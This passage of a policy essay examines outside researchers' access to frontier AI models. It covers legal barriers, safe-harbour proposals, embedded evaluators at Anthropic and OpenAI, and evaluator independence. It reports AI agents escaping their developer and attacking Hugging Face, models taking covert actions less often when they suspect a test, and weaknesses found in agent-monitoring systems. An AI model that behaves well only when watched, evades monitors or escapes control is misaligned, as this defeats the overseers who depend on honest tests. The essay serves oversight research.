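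A wiki keeps a public history of every edit, so the volunteers could reconstruct what the agents wrote and when. They could not see the agents' instructions or learn what OpenAI's staff knew. The volunteers found the agents only because the agents had got out, and outsiders cannot find misbehaviour that stays on a company's own computers.

### Terms that forbid the test

A researcher has to try to break a model's safeguards to find out whether they hold, but the companies' terms commonly prohibit that. OpenAI's, for example, have barred users from bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations". A researcher who does so faces little risk under US hacking law, for the same reasons as people who use fake profiles on websites, but can lose the account that the work depends on.

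Developers have banned or warned outsiders who probed their models. Reid Southen, a film artist, showed in late 2023 that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him, then banned him again after he opened a new account and published more examples. In September 2024, OpenAI sent warnings to users who had asked its new model o1 about its hidden reasoning. One of them ran a programme at Mozilla that pays people for finding flaws in AI models. OpenAI said it hid the reasoning partly to protect its competitive advantage.

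A ban discourages careful testers, particularly academics whose universities require them to respect contracts. A determined tester can get around it by opening another account or using a service that resells the model.

### The copyright exemption that regulators refused

Researchers also worried about copyright law. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions, and one already covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for another exemption to let researchers bypass the protections on generative AI models to study bias and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported the idea.

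The Librarian refused the exemption. The Copyright Office accepted that the research mattered, but found that the main obstacle was companies' control over their own platforms through terms and account bans, which an exemption from section 1201 would not remove. This was probably right on the evidence researchers presented, since an exemption would not have restored Southen's account. The reasoning also helps researchers a little, because it suggests that typing a clever prompt is often not the kind of circumvention the law forbids. But it doesn't guarantee this, and someone who has to break a technical lock to examine a model still risks liability. The next decision is due in 2027.

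### Would a safe harbour protect research or misuse?

Companies can remove any obstacle their own rules create for outside researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they promise not to punish good-faith research that follows stated rules. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Companies would agree not to sue researchers, which is the legal safe harbour, or close their accounts for their tests, which is the technical one. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Because a company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, an independent body such as a university could vet people beforehand, or the company could explain each suspension and offer a proper appeal.

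Companies have adopted parts of this:

- OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already had legal promises for some security research. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft. Anthropic and Meta reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, which leaves a researcher guessing.
- In the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter that contains this promise, and Meta refused. It covers evaluators to whom a company has given access for studying a few severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, so someone testing for racial bias on an ordinary account cannot rely on it.
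- In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard promise for AI research that any of its clients can adopt.

As of early 2026, no leading developer appeared to have promised ordinary researchers that it would not close their accounts.

The main objection to the proposal is that people with bad intentions would call themselves researchers. Someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon types much the same prompts as someone checking whether the model will give them, and if the model complies, the harm is done whoever asked. The legal half of the proposal hardly adds to that danger, because it protects only people who follow the rules, and the threat of a breach-of-contract suit does little to deter criminals. The technical half could add to it, because closing accounts is one of the few ways a company can interrupt an attack in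 progress. That is a good reason to vet people before they test for help with weapons, but not to ban people who test whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice, since a successful test of that kind hurts nobody.

Some tests are illegal even with the company's permission. In Britain and many other countries, creating a sexual image of a child is a crime, even to show that a model will do it. AI Forensics and CCDH avoided this problem by examining images that Grok had already posted. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved organisations test for such images before a model's release, which would require changing the criminal law.

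## What access do outside evaluators of frontier models have, and do the older cases support more?

Outsiders with an ordinary account can test the released version of a frontier model but cannot see what happens inside the company. A few organisations now have more access, at the developers' invitation. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices and examine some internal models and records.

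### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Gyges (2026) quotes and attacks the pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month, after details emerged of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

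Anthropic was first, announcing on 15 October that it had started giving this access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read that material and publish their conclusions.

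Six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's publications, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, but they have less access and more limited rights to publish.

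OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. On 16 November it went further and announced agreements with four organisations, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
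| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say |
| Goodfire | The internal calculations of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring systems later | One training run in the first phase |
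| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Six weeks, and no publication about internal-only models |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards success.)

OpenAI keeps a good deal of control over the access it gives Transluce, a non-profit lab. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce takes no payment and will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. Its complete, unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

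Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions.

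Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts the team but is not on a pre-approved list. None of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the Nightingale group that traced AI agents to a German wiki, told NPR that conversations with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

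By early December OpenAI and Apollo were arguing about scope. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching any definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI's announcement partly supports Apollo's complaint, since it promised access to "selected public and unreleased models" and to monitoring records. But it also described this as a first stage, and the word "selected" gives OpenAI wide discretion over which models to include.

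### What governments require

Little of this access is a legal right. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

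California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. A company that used no outsiders can comply by saying so. Developers also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state, but California exempts these from its public records law, so a journalist could not get them through a records request, the way ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores.

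New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar disclosure rules and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, the regulator that investigated the Apple Card. Neither state gives outside evaluators a right to enter a company or see a model.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories should have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. They have to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not specify what that means in practice.

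The code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Companies had often allowed much less. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, got about a week.

### Three levels of access

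Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make "appropriate" more concrete. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query it before release, read its written reasoning, and use versions without safety training | Ask a version that does not refuse about a dangerous pathogen, to find out whether the normal version lacks the knowledge or is only declining to share it |
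| AL2, grey-box | Train it on their own data and see the probability of each possible next word | Train it on a few examples of a dangerous task, to look for an ability that ordinary questions do not bring out |
| AL3, white-box | Read and change its internal calculations | Look for internal signs that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test |

The levels also cover information about the model. At AL1, evaluators get a list of the model's safeguards and the standing instructions the developer gives it. At AL2, they also get a detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests. At AL3, they also get the full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data.

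Evaluators can detect rare behaviour in fewer runs if they can see the model's probabilities. Suppose that, at one point in a task, a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the word that begins a forbidden action. An evaluator who runs the task 1,000 times and sees only the outputs has a 37 per cent chance of never observing that word (0.999 to the power of 1,000). With access to the probabilities, the evaluator can read off the 0.001 on the first run. Real misbehaviour rarely depends on a single word, so seeing the probabilities will usually save fewer runs than in this example.

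Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for developers now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. They match their levels to three standards in the code, "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative", but concede that others could read the code differently. They are inconsistent about time, describing AL1 evaluators as too rushed to design their own tests but allowing them the same 20 business days as AL2 evaluators.

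The autumn agreements only partly match these access levels. Goodfire analyses the inside of OpenAI's models, which is close to AL3, but mainly to help OpenAI. Transluce will see large numbers of internal transcripts and the models' raw reasoning, but it has not announced that it can train the models or read their internal calculations.

### The argument from the older cases

People who want outside evaluators to have more access can draw on the health score, COMPAS, Gender Shades, the Dutch benefits scandal and the Apple Card. The argument runs roughly as follows:

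1. Developers missed harms in their own algorithms, or denied them.
2. Outsiders found those harms when they had data that the developer did not control.
3. The findings made a difference because the outsiders could publish them.
4. Frontier models resemble the older algorithms in these respects.
5. So outsiders should get more access to frontier models than developers now choose to give.

The argument is better than it looks for some kinds of access and worse for others.

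### Did developers miss the harms or deny them?

Three of the older cases clearly support giving outside evaluators more access. The Dutch tax office gave a false answer about nationality. The face-analysis companies sold products that often misclassified darker-skinned women. The manufacturer of the health score had national data that could have revealed the bias, but it tested for it only after the hospital researchers showed it what to look for.

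That manufacturer then confirmed the finding. This complicates the argument because it suggests that a developer may check its product honestly once someone asks the right question, and can do so on a scale no outsider could match. But the researchers knew what to ask only because they had a hospital's records, so a way to put questions to developers may not be enough.

COMPAS is a doubtful example of a developer denying a harm, because Northpointe disputed which measure of fairness should count, and its own figures were largely right.

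As far as sex discrimination goes, the Apple Card case does not support the claim, since the regulator did not confirm customers' suspicions. But it does suggest another reason for access. The suspicion lasted 16 months because nobody outside the companies had the applicants' data, and a quick, credible check would have helped the bank a lot. A company confident in its model should see some advantage in letting outsiders examine it.

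Frontier developers test their products far more than Northpointe did, but they miss things too. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026 in which staff spent three weeks attacking the systems a company uses to monitor its own AI agents, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI later in the year. Both found new vulnerabilities. At OpenAI, the testers (one from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation) learned that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began, which no one could have discovered from a customer's account. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

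### Did the data have to be outside the developer's control?

In the health score, COMPAS and Gender Shades cases, outsiders did not need the developer's records, so its refusal did not matter. The Dutch tax office and Goldman Sachs held the records themselves, but could not refuse when a regulator made them hand the records over.

None of the five investigations relied on an invitation, so they provide no direct evidence of how well invitations work. That makes them weak support for embedded evaluators, who depend on records that the company can decline to show them. The closest thing to a test is the false answer that the Dutch tax office gave voluntarily.

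I read the older cases as good evidence for giving someone a legal power to demand records, but as weak evidence for white-box access, which needs a separate argument. The hospital researchers explained the health score's bias without seeing its code. The Dutch authority saw scorecards from inside the model, but the other investigators worked from outputs and records.

### How much did publication matter?

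Publication mattered a great deal for COMPAS, because outsiders could find ProPublica's mistake only in data that ProPublica had released. The evidence from Gender Shades is mixed, because IBM presumably began its repairs after the researchers warned it privately and before any press report. A private report can lead to a repair, but it cannot let other researchers correct the evaluator or help a legislator decide whether the repair was enough.

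The new arrangements are weakest on redaction. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions, and METR thought that revealing those passages would have had some downside for the company, while the public would have learned little about the risk. When METR tested agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early that year, it also found that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, with exceptions it noted (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

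By November the position had changed. METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own AI research and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said the missing details "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since a method for speeding up AI research is about the most valuable secret such a company has, and spreading it could accelerate a dangerous race. But readers have to take the conclusions on trust, much as they did with the Apple Card report. METR did at least negotiate the right to disclose that material had been redacted and which of its findings depended on it.

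Even so, METR's access let it check a public statement against a private one. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. From the company's figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but few readers would have guessed from "not yet" how close the figure was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

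### Forecasts have no outcome data

Like the developers in the older cases, frontier developers hold most of the evidence and have a commercial reason to interpret it generously. The older methods carry over fairly well to harms such as biased career advice. But embedded evaluators mostly study whether a model might one day help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Those catastrophes have not happened, so evaluators have no records comparable to the ones ProPublica used to look up who had been arrested within two years.

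Repeated testing can miss rare failures. If an evaluator runs *n* independent tests and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. So 10,000 clean tests rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. If customers ran the model 10 million times a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean about 3,000 failures a day. That may be acceptable if the failure is an embarrassing reply, but not if it is an agent attacking another company's computers.

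Investigating incidents is closer to the older work, because the event has already left traces. METR also did a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. Such investigations can correct a forecast, but only after the harm has occurred.

### Models that recognise a test

The calculation above also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. This was true of older algorithms such as the Rotterdam model, which gave a person the same score whoever was asking. But a frontier model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

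Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 5 per cent of the tasks it classifies as real, and never in those it classifies as tests. If it correctly identifies 80 per cent of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 1 per cent (0.2 × 5), a fifth of the rate in real use. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model. When the experimenters removed passages of the model's reasoning in which it considered whether it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The baselines differed, so only the change within each half is informative, but both changes suggest that o3 acts covertly less often when it considers whether it is in a test. The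 experimenters had to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not allow.

A model may also recognise a test without writing this down. When Anthropic examined the internal calculations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model mentioned such awareness in 0.8 per cent. In a later analysis, Anthropic used a different technique and got a figure of 16 per cent. Such techniques can make mistakes, and the gap between 6.5 and 16 is a reason not to treat either as a precise rate. Still, an evaluator who could read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of what Anthropic found.

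Apollo concludes that evaluators need a model's raw reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, the ability to train the model, and its internal calculations. It also proposes a parity rule, under which outside evaluators should get whatever kinds of access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that they do not need it. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from this access. But the parity rule is hard to fault, because a company that relied on a kind of access to reach its conclusion has conceded that the access is useful. This seems to me the best argument for white-box access, and it relies very little on the older cases.

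### Theft, dangerous knowledge and cost

The hospital that shared its records risked its patients' privacy. A frontier developer risks more, because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any safeguards. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, held three workshops on the problem with evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the dangers into seven categories:

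- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from what evaluators learn
- tampering with the model
- discovery of ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen passwords or keys
- access that nobody switches off when the work ends

They rate how severe each danger is for six types of access, from simple queries to the model's internals and the company's computing equipment. They then match the dangers with technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. Under familiar computer security principles, evaluators should see only what their task requires, for a limited time, and everyone should plan as if a breach will occur.

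Google supported the project, and the severity ratings depend on participants' judgement. But the approach seems right, because it matches precautions to each kind of access instead of treating access as a matter of whether to trust evaluators. For instance, developers can give white-box access without handing over a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can send commands to a model that stays on the developer's servers, or work on site, as they now do at Anthropic and OpenAI.

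Evaluators are also targets for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and shares information about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who use codenames (METR, 2026). These precautions are sensible, but a small non-profit will struggle to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service, which is a reason to leave the most sensitive material on the developer's premises.

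Dangerous knowledge is harder to contain because people can remember it and take it elsewhere. An evaluator who finds a way past the safeguards against biological weapons has a method that attackers want. ProPublica was right to publish its full method, but this evaluator should not. One compromise is to publish that a safeguard failed and how badly, and give the method only to the developer and perhaps a government body.

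The main burdens on the developer are staff time and delay. Staff have to prepare the systems, answer questions and supervise the evaluators, and a model can change so much in 20 business days that the version tested is not the one released. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms, appointing a single liaison officer and reserving deeper access for large jumps in ability. Companies already accept some of these burdens voluntarily, so they presumably don't find them prohibitive.

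### Evaluators who depend on the company

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails in one respect, because a bank cannot send its supervisors away. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff and too little independence. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

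METR has some protection. It has a policy on conflicts of interest, and it does not need Anthropic's money because it is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It does accept access and free use of models from the companies it studies, but it has also been willing to criticise them. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. At the time, METR expected the company to revise the public version. Gyges is right that this is not regulation, but it is more scrutiny than a company would get from an evaluator afraid of losing access.

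Goodfire is less clearly independent. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Some researchers count an evaluator as a third party only if it has no contract with the developer, and none of the embedded evaluators would meet that definition.

Evaluators also depend on the company's employees, and firings at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely those employees can speak. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the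 dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

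Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the evidence is inside OpenAI. If the company's account is right, the lesson may be that staff need clear rules about what they can tell evaluators, such as the pre-approved list in Apollo's agreement. If the researchers' account is right, OpenAI punished people for the conversations that make an evaluator's access useful. METR continued its work at OpenAI after the dismissals, publishing its criticisms of the company's monitoring 13 days later and signing a new agreement with it in November. But under either account, employees who notice something wrong now have a reason to keep quiet, and evaluators cannot measure how much they withhold.

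The Dutch investigators had compulsory powers to enter the tax office and question its staff, so they did not have to rely on goodwill. California's SB 53 bars AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people within the company. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators.
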